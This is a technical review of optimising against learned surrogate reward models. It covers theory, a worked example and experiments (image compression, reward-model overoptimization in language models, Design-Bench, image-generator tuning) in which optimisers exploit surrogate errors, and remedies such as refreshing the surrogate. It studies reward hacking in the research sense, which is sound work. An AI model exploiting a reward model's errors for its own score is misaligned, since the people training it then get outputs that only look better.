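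Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove a version of this for small neural networks. They consider classifiers with one hidden layer, and train only that layer's weights. The data have d coordinates but vary in only d − ℓ directions. With high probability, the part of the trained network's gradient that points away from the data has a length of at least

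√(kℓ / (2md))

where m is the number of hidden units and k the number active for the input in question. If half the units are active and the data leave 90% of directions empty, this is about 0.47, and it doesn't shrink with more data of the same kind. Starting from smaller weights or penalising large ones does reduce it.

Real data are rarely confined so strictly, but they often come close. Melamed and colleagues report that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, each stored as 3,072 numbers. In the remaining directions, training constrains the slope only weakly, because a wrong slope there adds little to the training loss.

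Physicists found the same effect in a problem similar to surrogate ascent. Li, Snyder and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding Machine-learned Density Functionals*, trained a model to predict the kinetic energy of particles in a box from their density at 500 grid points. They generated the densities from potentials with nine adjustable parameters, so the data covered at most nine dimensions of a 500-dimensional space. To find the density the particles would take, a physicist minimises the total energy, which requires the model's derivative.

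The learned energies were accurate, but their derivative was not. *Finding Density Functionals with Machine Learning* (2011) traced the noise in the derivative to dimensions in which the data hardly vary. *Orbital-free Bond Breaking via Machine Learning* (2013) then compared a learned derivative with the exact one. The two looked very different, but agreed once the researchers projected both onto the space that the data covered. This is good evidence for the explanation, because it shows that the gradient's error was in directions outside that space.

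Gradient ascent tends to keep moving the output in directions that the training data cover poorly. In well-covered directions, the surrogate's scores level off roughly where the exact scores do, so its gradient shrinks as the output improves. In a poorly covered direction, the slope may be left over from the starting weights or from a chance pattern in the sample, and nothing in training has made it level off. If the slope stays the same, every step moves the output by η times the slope in the same direction. Leftover slopes are as likely to be negative as positive, but the surrogate's score rises either way, because ascent moves the output in the opposite direction when the slope is negative.

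The exact score often falls in these directions. For example, photographs rarely contain pixel-level static, and a good image scorer would penalize it. A surrogate trained only on ordinary photographs might not have had enough examples of static to learn that penalty.

An accurate gradient at the start doesn't prevent this. In a second flow problem, with a single rotating cylinder, the gradient of Kong and Fresca's surrogate had a correlation of 0.996 with the simulator's where they had checked it. Training a controller through the surrogate without restraint still made the objective 0.52% worse than no control, because training moved to rotations where the surrogate's gradient was wrong.

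### A worked example with two coordinates

Let each output have two coordinates, u and v, and let

R = 2u − u² − v²

S = 2u − u² + 0.5v

The exact score has its maximum of 1 at u = 1, v = 0. The surrogate matches the exact score's dependence on u but replaces the penalty on v with a slope of 0.5, so its error is E = 0.5v + v².

Suppose v is normally distributed in the training data, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The mean squared error on this data is 0.25 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.0001 = 0.0028, or a root-mean-square error of about 0.053. If u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the surrogate accounts for about 97% of the variance in the exact scores, which most engineers would accept.

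Start at (0, 0) with η = 0.1. The surrogate's slope in u is 2 − 2u, so each step closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 1, and after t steps u = 1 − 0.8^t. Its slope in v is always 0.5, so v grows by 0.05 at every step and equals 0.05t. Since 2u − u² = 1 − (1 − u)², substituting these values gives

R(t) = 1 − 0.64^t − 0.0025t²

S(t) = 1 − 0.64^t + 0.025t

| Step | v | Surrogate score | Exact score | Surrogate error | Realised fraction |
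|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | – |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.640 | 0.580 | 0.060 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 1.081 | 0.841 | 0.240 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.238 | 0.738 | 0.500 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.500 | 0.000 | 1.500 | 0.00 |

The exact score peaks near 0.841 at step 6 and falls back to about 0 by step 20. The surrogate's score rises at every step and reaches 1.5, higher than any output's exact score can be. By then v is ten standard deviations from the training mean.

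The formulas for a single step predict this fairly well. At the start, ∇R is (2, 0) and ∇E is (0, 0.5). These are at right angles, so R should rise by about 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 and E by about 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. The actual changes are 0.3575 and 0.0275, and the differences come from curvature. At step t, ∇R·∇S equals 4 × 0.64^t − 0.05t. It is positive up to step 5 and negative from step 6, when the exact score begins to fall.

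A slope of −0.5 would have given the same scores, with v going to −1 instead of 1. With a slope of 0, v would never have moved and the exact score would have approached 1, even though the surrogate still had no penalty on v. A surrogate can be wrong about a coordinate without doing harm if its gradient doesn't move the output along that coordinate.

### Curvature, step size and stopping time

The first-order argument implies that the error tends to rise, but not that the exact gain vanishes in every run. In the example above, stopping at any step from 1 to 19 would give a better output than the starting output, and stopping at step 6 would achieve 84% of the best possible exact score.

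R loses more when it curves more sharply in the direction of the drift. If the penalty on v were 0.1v² instead of v², the exact score in the same run would peak at about 0.96 at step 10 and still be 0.90 at step 20. The surrogate's final score would still be 1.5, which overstates the gain, but the output would be nearly as good as possible.

Smaller steps don't help much by themselves. With η halved to 0.05, the output follows almost the same path at half the speed. The exact score peaks at 0.83 at step 12 and is back near 0 at step 40. The result depends mainly on how far the output travels, which is determined by the step size and the number of steps together.

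Hoang, Fadhel and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Surrogates for Offline Black-Box Optimization via Gradient Matching*, turn this into a worst-case limit. They compare T steps of ascent on the surrogate with T steps on the exact function from the same starting point, and prove that the two final exact scores differ by at most

Tηℓ(1 + ημ)^(T−1) × (the largest value of |∇E|)

Here ℓ is the steepest slope of the exact function and μ caps how quickly its gradient changes. With μ = 2, 200 steps of size 0.001 give an informative limit of about 0.3ℓ times the largest gradient error. With 100 steps of size 0.1, the multiplier is nearly 700 million, which makes the limit too large to be informative. Hoang and colleagues point out that very short runs don't solve the problem, because an optimiser that barely moves stays close to the exact optimiser's result but gains almost nothing.

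The limit also uses the largest gradient error anywhere, including places that the run never visits. The theorem by Qian and colleagues for convex functions needs accuracy only along the path. If the gradient error there never exceeds ζ, and the optimiser has to stay within a region of diameter D, then the average of the points it visits is within

(G + ζ)D/√T + ζD

of the true minimum, where G is the function's steepest slope. More steps shrink the first part of this sum. They leave ζD as it was, but they don't make it grow either, so in this setting a long run is safe. The guarantee depends on the gradient staying accurate wherever the optimiser goes, which is what fails when ascent leaves the data.

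Gradients can also be useful when the score is consistently inflated. In *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), agents learn to behave well towards one another by differentiating through learned models of the other agents. Those models are off by at most 0.012 at any point on a test grid, and by about zero on average. The predicted rewards are still consistently too high, which the paper attributes to small errors compounding over about 50 interactions. Even so, the gradients improve behaviour in the real environment, and the inflation stays roughly constant.

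In the physics problem, better models eventually made long runs possible. *Deep learning density functionals for gradient descent optimization* (2022) found that the search was unstable with a standard neural network unless the researchers stopped it early, which reduced accuracy. A network that averages across its internal channels avoided the problem. By 2025, with the learned functional in *Stable and Accurate Orbital-Free DFT Powered by Machine Learning*, gradient descent on smaller molecules could run until the gradient's length fell to about 10⁻¹³ in atomic energy units.

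## Experiments in which a frozen surrogate was exploited

In one of the clearest cases of exploitation, Chen, Bampis and colleagues (*ProxIQA*, 2019) trained an image compressor through a learned surrogate, then compared the surrogate's scores with those of the metric it imitated.

The metric was VMAF, which Netflix developed to measure video quality. VMAF compares a distorted picture with the original, computes several features and combines them into a score out of 100 that predicts how viewers would rate the picture. It treats a still image as a video frame without motion. In this experiment, VMAF has the role of the exact reward model. The team needed a surrogate because metrics of this kind generally can't be differentiated.

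### A compressor trained through an imitation of VMAF

The surrogate was a small convolutional network that predicted the VMAF score from a patch of an original image and the compressed version of the same patch. The compressor was a separate network, with an encoder that turned an image into a short code and a decoder that rebuilt the image from the code. Its training minimised a weighted sum of the code's length, the pixel-by-pixel error and the gap between the surrogate's predicted score and a perfect score. The surrogate's gradient passed back through the rebuilt image to the compressor's weights, so the optimiser adjusted a generator rather than a single image.

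When the surrogate was trained in advance and then frozen, the compressor learned to exploit its errors. On the patches that the compressor produced during training, the surrogate's mean score quickly approached 100, the top of the scale, while the mean VMAF score stayed much lower. For one compressed photograph, the surrogate's score was 97.74, while the VMAF score was 5.35.

Chen and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that public collections of distorted images mostly contain JPEG artefacts, blur and added noise, whereas a neural compressor produces other distortions, which change as it trains. The second is that the search for high scores turns the compressor's outputs into adversarial examples.

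The experiment doesn't separate the effect of following the surrogate's gradient from the effect of unfamiliar input, since a surrogate that has never seen a neural compressor's output might overrate it anyway. However, unfamiliarity alone would probably produce errors in both directions, and it doesn't explain well why the scores climbed almost to the maximum.

### Retraining the surrogate at every step

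The team's remedy was to refresh the surrogate. Each training step had two parts:

1. Hold the surrogate's weights fixed and update the compressor to score higher on it.
2. Run VMAF on the patches that the compressor has just produced, and update the surrogate to reduce its squared error on them.

Any distortion that the surrogate scored too highly therefore became training data for it almost immediately. With this change, the surrogate's mean score and the mean VMAF score were nearly equal from early in training.

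With eight patches per step and 2.1 million steps, the remedy would have required about 17 million exact VMAF scores. That is practical for VMAF but wouldn't be for a judge that writes hundreds of tokens per verdict. Refreshing the surrogate at every step supplies a gradient but loses most of the speed that people usually distil a reward model to gain.

The refreshed surrogate led to real gains on VMAF itself. The baseline was the same compressor trained only on pixel error and code length. At equal VMAF scores, the new compressor's files were on average 23% smaller than the baseline's on 24 Kodak photographs, 24% smaller on 100 Tecnick images and 22% smaller on 223 Netflix billboard images. They were also 2% to 8% smaller at equal scores on three other perceptual metrics. On a measure based only on pixel error, they were 5% to 7% larger at equal quality, as expected, because the baseline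 was trained to minimise that error.

They also measured how much a refreshed surrogate loses compared with the exact model. SSIM, an older quality metric, is differentiable, so they could train the compressor on it directly. With the same pixel penalty in both runs, direct training saved 22.4% at equal SSIM, and training through a surrogate saved 19.0%, about 85% as much. There is no such comparison for VMAF.

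Finally, 41 volunteers compared pairs of compressed images. The study used ten of the Kodak photographs, each compressed to four sizes by the VMAF-trained compressor and by the one trained on pixel error. The team converted the volunteers' choices into quality scores with the Bradley–Terry model. At equal scores, the VMAF-trained compressor's files were 17.7% smaller on average, and the reduction ranged from 9% to 32.3% across individual photographs.

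This is fairly strong evidence that the gains served the intended goal, though about 70% of the volunteers already knew something about image processing. The saving is smaller than the 23% measured with VMAF on all 24 photographs. VMAF's errors and the choice of ten photographs may each explain part of the difference.

### Small reward models trained on a larger one

The best-known experiment on language-model rewards is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Gao, Schulman and Hilton used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the exact model, in place of human labellers, and called it the "gold" reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The team held back a tenth of the pairs and trained surrogates of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

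They then optimised a language model's answers against each frozen surrogate, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. Neither method follows the surrogate's gradient with respect to an answer, so the results are evidence about optimising against a learned copy in general, not about gradient ascent on inputs. To make the scores comparable, they afterwards shifted every model's scores so that the starting language model averaged zero, and rescaled the surrogates' scores to fit soft labels on held-out pairs.

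As optimisation continued, the surrogate's score kept rising, while the exact score rose, peaked and then fell. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues measured how far the optimised answers had moved from the starting model's answers. Their distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions. The exact score then followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

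R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted to each surrogate. Roughly, α describes how quickly the exact score improves early on, and β how strongly the gains later reverse.

Under the best-of-n formula, the exact score peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β), and returns to zero at twice that distance. Under the reinforcement-learning formula, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. The reinforcement-learning formula can't hold near d = 0, because its slope is infinite there.

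The team chose the best-of-n formula using runs with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so its maximum rose from about 6 to about 10.

Larger surrogates had smaller values of β, so their exact scores took longer to fall. More training data also helped, but surrogates trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not improve the exact score, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons gave a much higher one. Penalizing distance from the starting model did not improve the exact score at a given distance. The penalty had an effect similar to stopping early, although the team warns that this may depend on the training settings.

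#### Why the exact score falls

The tendency of any search to select positive errors can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the error is independent of the exact score and both are normally distributed. Among outputs with a given surrogate score, the expected exact gain is then the claimed gain multiplied by

Var(R) / (Var(R) + Var(E))

If the variances are equal, half the gain in the surrogate's score is real. That fraction stays the same however high the surrogate's score goes, so the exact score should keep rising with it.

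Since the exact score fell, the error must behave differently at high surrogate scores. Gao and colleagues think this is mainly because optimisation moves the answers away from the surrogate's training data. For example, a surrogate might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They did not test this explanation separately.

Single prompts can look quite different from the averages. One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a 12-million-parameter surrogate choosing the answer:

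| Candidates | Chosen answer | Surrogate score | Exact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling reply about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 100 replaced the correct answer with nonsense and raised the surrogate's score by 0.67. By 30,000 candidates the exact score had recovered, although on average it falls with heavy optimisation. The exact model also made its own error by scoring the pothole above the sponge.

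Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the effect of refreshing the surrogate in reinforcement learning. If the total distance d is divided into k equal stages, with a new surrogate for each, the predicted final exact score rises by βd log k. Ten stages would add about 2.3βd. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same for each new surrogate, and they did not test it experimentally. Still, it agrees with the image compression results.

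*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as the reference. The formula had about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so these results don't show that the logarithm is the right form.

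### How much data the surrogate needs

The 2022 experiment varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. Let M be the number of comparisons and K the largest KL divergence from the starting model that the engineer allows. They prove that the average exact gain is at most

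σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the exact scores and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The proof assumes that the exact scores are independent draws from a normal distribution.

M sets a limit because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about the rest. About 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to the prompt, and the best of that many normal draws is expected to exceed the average by at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)). Once K reaches about log(pM), letting the optimiser move further can't raise this limit and increases the risk of exploiting the surrogate.

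To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the exact model and trained surrogates of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each surrogate, they found the highest average exact score that best-of-n sampling reached with n up to 8,192. With the smallest surrogate, a linear fit in √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variance in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a fit in √M and 57.1% for a fit in M.

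Extra data therefore has sharply diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

The exact form is less certain. With the smallest surrogate, a line in log M accounted for 99.0% of the variance, and the statistical test could not distinguish it from √(log M). √(log M) fit better for the larger surrogates when the labels had no added noise. The experiment used 300 comparisons per prompt at every dataset size, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the benefit attributed to more comparisons may therefore come from more varied prompts.

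The new result adds a data limit to the older formulas but doesn't replace their account of the decline, because it gives only an upper bound on the exact gain, which doesn't determine how far the score falls when optimisation goes too far. Like the 2022 experiment, it also has little direct bearing on input gradients. Its second optimiser, exponential tilting, gives more weight to high-scoring answers from a fixed pool and never creates new ones.

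### Plain gradient ascent in Design-Bench

*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) reports results for gradient ascent on the outputs themselves. The benchmark gives each method a fixed set of scored designs, hides many of the best ones and evaluates the method's proposals with an exact model. Depending on the task, this model is a table of measurements, a simulator, a real training run or a model trained on a larger dataset.

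The simplest method in the comparison fits a neural network to the scores and freezes it. It then takes 200 steps of gradient ascent from each of the 128 best designs in the training data. The scores below are averages over eight runs, scaled so that the worst design in the full dataset, including the hidden part, scores 0 and the best scores 1.

| Task | Best training design | Best of 128 after ascent | Median after ascent |
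|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequence, 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.609 |
| DNA sequence, 10 letters | 0.467 | 0.657 | 0.474 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.476 |
| Controller for a hopping robot | 1.000 | 1.035 | – |
| Neural network architecture | 0.436 | 0.433 | 0.433 |
| Body of the D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.509 |
| Body of the Ant robot | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.134 |

The benchmark has an eighth task, on drug molecules, but the paper's own tables give inconsistent scores for it.

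Ant is the clear failure. The ascent started from the best training design, among others, but none of the 128 final designs scored above 0.293 on average, so the best training design lost at least 0.27 on the exact model. Trabucco and colleagues don't report the surrogate's scores, but they recommend steps small enough to increase them. If the surrogate's scores rose here, its error must have risen by more than the exact score fell.

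Plain ascent did work well on the two DNA tasks and the superconductor task. On 8-letter DNA sequences, it more than doubled the best training score and came close to the score of the best possible sequence. On superconductors, its best design outscored those of every other type of method compared. On the hopping robot, its average score was also slightly above that of the best training design, but the standard deviation across runs was 0.482, so that gain is weak evidence.

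These are gains by the exact model's standard, but the realised fraction is unknown without the surrogate's scores.

The middle column of results also somewhat overstates what an engineer could expect in practice, because finding the best of 128 designs takes 128 exact evaluations. An engineer who could test only one design, chosen at random, should expect a score closer to the median, which on 10-letter DNA sequences was only 0.007 above the best training design.

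#### Why the tasks may differ

The 8-letter task leaves little room to move far from the training data, which contains half of the roughly 65,000 possible sequences. For 10-letter sequences, the training set covers about 5% of the possibilities, and the gain was smaller.

Ascent succeeded on Superconductor designs, which have 86 numbers, but failed on Ant designs, which have 60, so the number of dimensions alone doesn't explain the results. The robot tasks are unusually sensitive to small changes, so even a short move in a wrong direction can sharply lower the exact score. For example, Trabucco and colleagues show that slightly turning one of D'Kitty's front legs can drastically reduce its performance.

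The superconductor result may also be partly due to the exact model, a random forest. It predicts by averaging scores from its training data, so it can't score a design below the worst one in that data. A simulator, by contrast, can record a total failure when a robot falls over. Laboratory tests of the proposed materials might have been less favourable.

Plain ascent was also sensitive to its settings. On the hopping robot, it did about 1.4 times worse without standardized inputs and scores. Its results also depended on the number of steps, which the team had no method for choosing without exact scores.

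Gradient ascent can still solve the Ant task with a frozen surrogate if the surrogate's training prepares it for the search. Gradient ascent on conservative objective models reached 0.944. In *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) reached 0.941 by training the surrogate to rank good designs above poor ones and then following its gradient. Both methods kept the surrogate fixed during the search.

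Lyu and colleagues also measured how often surrogates rank a nearly optimal design below a worse one. On a two-dimensional test function, they trained surrogates on the worst 60% of designs. With all three training methods, the surrogates made more ranking errors as the comparison included designs further from the training data, though better training reduced the errors.

### What the cases have in common and how they differ

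In all three sets of experiments, the surrogate learned from outputs produced before the optimisation, and the search then favoured outputs that were poorly represented in that data. The exact score also fell under best-of-n sampling, so the failures did not require gradients.

These experiments differ in how well ordinary tests predicted the failure. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that surrogates with the same held-out loss withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. On Design-Bench, by contrast, the rank correlations reported earlier between held-out error and the quality of the final design were close to zero. This may be because best-of-n answers stay fairly close to those in the held-out set, while gradient ascent can produce inputs unlike any in the data. That explanation is a guess, because no experiment here tests both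 optimisers on the same surrogate.

The experiments also differ in how clearly they show when exploitation began. Gao and colleagues tracked the exact score throughout and saw it peak. The compression experiment also tracked both scores, and the gap between them opened early. Design-Bench gives only the scores after 200 steps, so the Ant designs may have improved for the first 10 or 20 steps before getting worse, or declined from the start.

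None of these experiments directly tests gradient ascent on individual outputs through a distilled reward model. The compression team used the surrogate's gradient to adjust a generator's weights, not individual outputs, and its exact model was not a language-model reward model. Gao and colleagues used language-model rewards but no input gradients. Design-Bench applies gradient ascent to individual outputs but reports neither the surrogate's scores nor the path of the ascent. A direct test would run the ascent through a distilled reward model and record the scores from both the distilled model and the original at each step.

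## When ascent on a surrogate gives real gains

Ascent on a surrogate can give real gains, despite the failures in image compression and robot design. Several teams have followed a surrogate's gradient and found large gains when they measured the result on the exact model. Most of them used more than one safeguard at once, so it is often unclear which one made the difference.

### Retraining the surrogate while tuning an image generator

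Jia and colleagues designed LaSRO (Latent-space Surrogate Reward Optimization) for generators that produce a picture in one or two steps instead of the usual dozens. Their main exact reward model was ImageReward, a network trained on human preferences to rate how well an image fits its prompt and how good it looks. ImageReward is differentiable, but the team used only its scores, as if its gradient were unavailable.

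The surrogate takes as input an image's latent, a compressed list of numbers that a decoder turns into pixels. In the first stage of training, the generator stays fixed and makes images for random prompts. ImageReward scores the decoded images, and the surrogate learns from pairs of better and worse images with the Bradley–Terry loss. This stage took 30,000 steps, or about 12 hours on eight H100 processors.

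The second stage alternates between two updates:

1. The generator makes new images, and the optimiser changes the generator's weights along the surrogate's gradient.
2. ImageReward ranks the new images, and the surrogate trains on the resulting pairs.

With ImageReward, the team made one surrogate update for each generator update. They updated the surrogate more often for two exact models that have no gradient. For every 10 generator updates, they made 20 surrogate updates when the score came from yes/no questions about the image, and 50 when it came from an automatic caption.

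They then measured the tuned generators with ImageReward itself, on prompts from a separate collection:

| Generator | Steps per image | ImageReward before | ImageReward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD-1B-LCM | 1 | 0.609 | 0.946 |
| SSD-1B-LCM | 2 | 0.781 | 0.998 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 1 | 0.817 | 0.904 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 2 | 0.839 | 0.957 |

On the two-step SSD-1B-LCM generator, three other methods that used ImageReward's scores without a surrogate reached at most 0.836, a gain about a quarter as large as LaSRO's.

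These gains are exact, but we can't tell what fraction of the surrogate's predicted gain was realised because the team doesn't report the surrogate's scores. The ascent could have exploited some of the surrogate's errors while also producing real improvement.

The team tested parts of the method by running one version that never retrained the surrogate in the second stage and another that used ImageReward's own gradient instead of the surrogate's. They conclude that the results support retraining and that the surrogate outperformed ImageReward's own gradient. They present both comparisons as curves without giving numbers, so the results are better evidence that retraining helped than of how much it helped.

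Retraining was only one of several safeguards. The generator kept training on its original task, which penalised drift. The team also subtracted a running average from the surrogate's score, divided the result by its running 90th percentile, and capped it at 1. As a result, the images that the surrogate rated highest, about a tenth of the total, had no effect on the reward part of the update.

Finally, the team reported the version of each generator with the best (lowest) Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of a reference collection. The version that scored 0.998 therefore may not be the one with the highest ImageReward score.

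The SDXL-Turbo runs show that the drift penalty wasn't essential. SDXL-Turbo's original training task depends on a network that its developers never released, so Jia and colleagues left out the penalty and made the learning rate 300 times smaller. The exact score still rose by 0.118 at two steps.

### A surrogate that changes at every iteration

*TDM-R1* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a refreshed surrogate to train a generator that makes an image in four steps. The exact model was GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, and such checks have no useful gradient.

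Each iteration has four parts:

1. The generator makes a group of images for one prompt.
2. GenEval scores each image.
3. The surrogate trains to score the images above the group's average higher than those below it, with more weight on images far from the average.
4. The optimiser updates the generator to score higher on the surrogate, with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

The GenEval score rose from 61% to 92%. The team derived the generator from a many-step model, which scored 63% using 80 network evaluations per image, compared with the generator's four. Placing objects correctly improved most, from 23% to 93%, and counting rose from 49% to 88%.

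A generator could reach a high GenEval score with ugly images, because GenEval doesn't measure beauty. The team therefore used five models that played no part in training to score images for a separate set of prompts. In a second run, the exact model measured how accurately the image reproduced requested words.

| Measure | Before | After training on GenEval | After training on text accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
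| GenEval | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Text accuracy | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.41 | 5.42 | 5.45 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 4.05 | 4.07 | 4.11 |
| ImageReward | 0.99 | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| PickScore | 22.36 | 22.39 | 22.62 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.30 | 3.55 | 3.51 |

No score got worse in either run, although several rises are too small to mean much. Two earlier methods that trained the 80-evaluation model on GenEval reached 95% and 97%, but their aesthetic scores fell from 5.39 to 5.25 and 5.31. The five extra models test whether the generator gamed GenEval, not whether it exploited the surrogate. The GenEval score is the evidence on the surrogate, because a generator that had only exploited the surrogate's errors would not have gained 31 points on the exact model.

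Luo and colleagues also compared their refreshed surrogate with a frozen one from an earlier method. The exact score rose faster and finished higher with the refreshed surrogate. But the frozen surrogate was trained on a different distribution of images from the four-step generator's, which put it at a disadvantage unrelated to being frozen. The drift penalty may also have prevented some exploitation.

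### How often the surrogate needs refreshing

The earlier two-coordinate example shows why refreshing works and when it can fail. The exact score in that example was R = 2u − u² − v². The surrogate had the correct slope in u but a constant slope of 0.5 in v, and the exact score had fallen back to about 0 by step 20.

Suppose that each refresh gives the surrogate the correct slope in v at the current output, which is −2v, and that the surrogate keeps this slope until the next refresh. With the same starting point and the same step size of 0.1, the results at step 20 are:

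| Refreshing | v at step 20 | Exact score at step 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Once, at step 6 | −0.54 | 0.71 |
| Every 10 steps | −0.50 | 0.75 |
| Every 5 steps | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Every 2 steps | 0.001 | 1.00 |

The single refresh works well at first and brings v back to zero at step 11, when the exact score is 0.99. But the surrogate then keeps pushing v in the same direction, and v becomes too negative.

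After the first refresh, each interval of k steps multiplies v by 1 − 0.2k. If k is less than 10, v shrinks towards zero. If k is exactly 10, v alternates between 0.5 and −0.5, and if k is greater than 10, the swings grow. Halving the step size would raise the limit to 20 steps, because the limit depends on how far the output moves between refreshes.

A real surrogate would learn the new slope only approximately, from a limited number of exact scores, so it might need shorter intervals between refreshes. Jia and colleagues (with ImageReward), Luo and colleagues, and the image compression team (with VMAF) refreshed theirs after every generator update. This schedule is the safest but needs the largest number of exact scores.

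### Leaving out the exact model's flaws

Following an imperfect copy can also give better results than following the original. Suppose the exact model wrongly rewards pixel-level static, so that R = Q + 2n, where Q is the image's quality and n is the amount of static. Direct ascent on R adds static. If the surrogate doesn't respond to static, then S = Q, and ascent on S leaves n unchanged. R increases less than it would with direct ascent, but the image is better.

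Li, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Guided Latent Consistency Distillation*, report a result that may fit this description. They trained a fast image generator to imitate a slow one, Stable Diffusion 2.1, and added a term that pushed the images towards higher scores on a reward model. When they directly followed the gradient of one such model, ImageReward, the images filled with high-frequency noise, which looks like fine static.

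They then trained the generator through a surrogate that took latents as input. At each iteration, they took one latent from a real image, one from the generator and one from a slowly updated copy of the generator. They retrained the surrogate to match the exact model's preference probabilities for each pair of latents, and the noise disappeared.

The team repeated the comparison with two other reward models, PickScore and HPSv2.1, both trained on human preferences. They scored every generator with HPSv2.1 and FID. The HPSv2.1 figures below are averages over four image styles, and the generators made every image in four steps.

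| Training | HPSv2.1 score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 20.2 | 19.05 |
| ImageReward, direct | 31.7 | 42.69 |
| ImageReward, through a surrogate | 26.9 | 17.20 |
| PickScore, direct | 29.1 | 22.02 |
| PickScore, through a surrogate | 24.0 | 16.27 |
| HPSv2.1, direct | 34.0 | 25.11 |
| HPSv2.1, through a surrogate | 28.2 | 17.52 |

With all three reward models, training through a surrogate gave a lower preference score than direct training but a much better FID. It also beat training without a reward model on both measures.

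The last two rows are the most useful for judging surrogate ascent because HPSv2.1 was both the exact model and the scorer. Training through the surrogate raised the exact score by 8.0 points, about 58% of the 13.7-point gain from direct training. In the image compression experiment, the corresponding share for SSIM was about 85%. Li and colleagues report no ImageReward scores for the ImageReward runs, so the exact gain there is unknown.

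#### A second reward model that missed the noise

HPSv2.1 gave the noisy images from direct ImageReward training an average score of 31.7, compared with 26.9 for the clean images from the surrogate run. An engineer who used HPSv2.1 as an independent check would have chosen the worse generator.

Li and colleagues suspect that resizing is the cause. HPSv2.1 shrinks each image to 224 by 224 pixels before scoring it, which makes fine noise hard to detect. This could explain why HPSv2.1 didn't penalise the noise, but it doesn't fully explain why the noise appeared. PickScore and CLIPScore (which measures how well an image matches its text) also shrink images to that size, yet the high-frequency noise did not appear in direct training even when the team gave HPSv2.1, PickScore or CLIPScore an extremely large weight. Direct training did produce other faults, such as repeated objects and oversaturated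 colours with HPSv2.1.

#### Three explanations for the cleaner images

The images may have been cleaner because the surrogate didn't copy ImageReward's flaw. But Li and colleagues also refreshed the surrogate at every iteration, so any noise that it scored higher than ImageReward did would soon have appeared in its training data. Refreshing can't correct a flaw in ImageReward itself, however. If ImageReward gives the noise high scores, a surrogate that copies it more closely should too.

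The surrogate runs may also have optimised less strongly. Where their exact gain is known, it was only 58% of the gain from the direct runs, so a direct run stopped at the same exact score might also have had a good FID. Comparing FID at equal exact scores would settle this, but the team does not report that comparison.

LaSRO doesn't separate these explanations either. Jia and colleagues used ImageReward's own gradient and didn't see the noise. They attribute the difference to timing, since they tuned a generator that had already learned to generate images in one or two steps, whereas Li and colleagues applied the reward during that learning. Whatever the reason, ImageReward's gradient doesn't always produce noise, so a surrogate isn't always needed to avoid it.

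A surrogate that ignores some details can also miss the exact model's penalties, like the earlier one that never learned to penalise static.

#### Smoothing a rough score

In LaSRO, using the surrogate's gradient worked better than using ImageReward's own gradient, even when ImageReward scored the results. For a single small step of a given length, no direction raises the ImageReward score faster than its own gradient, but a smoother surrogate can raise it more over many steps.

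Reversing the earlier example with ripples shows how. Let

R(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x)

S(x) = x

If the steps are small enough to follow the ripples, direct ascent on R from x = 0 stops at the top of the first ripple, near x = 0.0017, where the exact score is 0.0116. Ascent on S passes over the ripples and reaches an exact score of about 1.008 by x = 1, even though the surrogate's slope is wrong almost everywhere.

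Jia and colleagues found that LaSRO tolerated noise added to ImageReward's scores fairly well, and they think this partly explains LaSRO's advantage. Neither this finding nor the ripple example proves that ImageReward's score is rough in this way.

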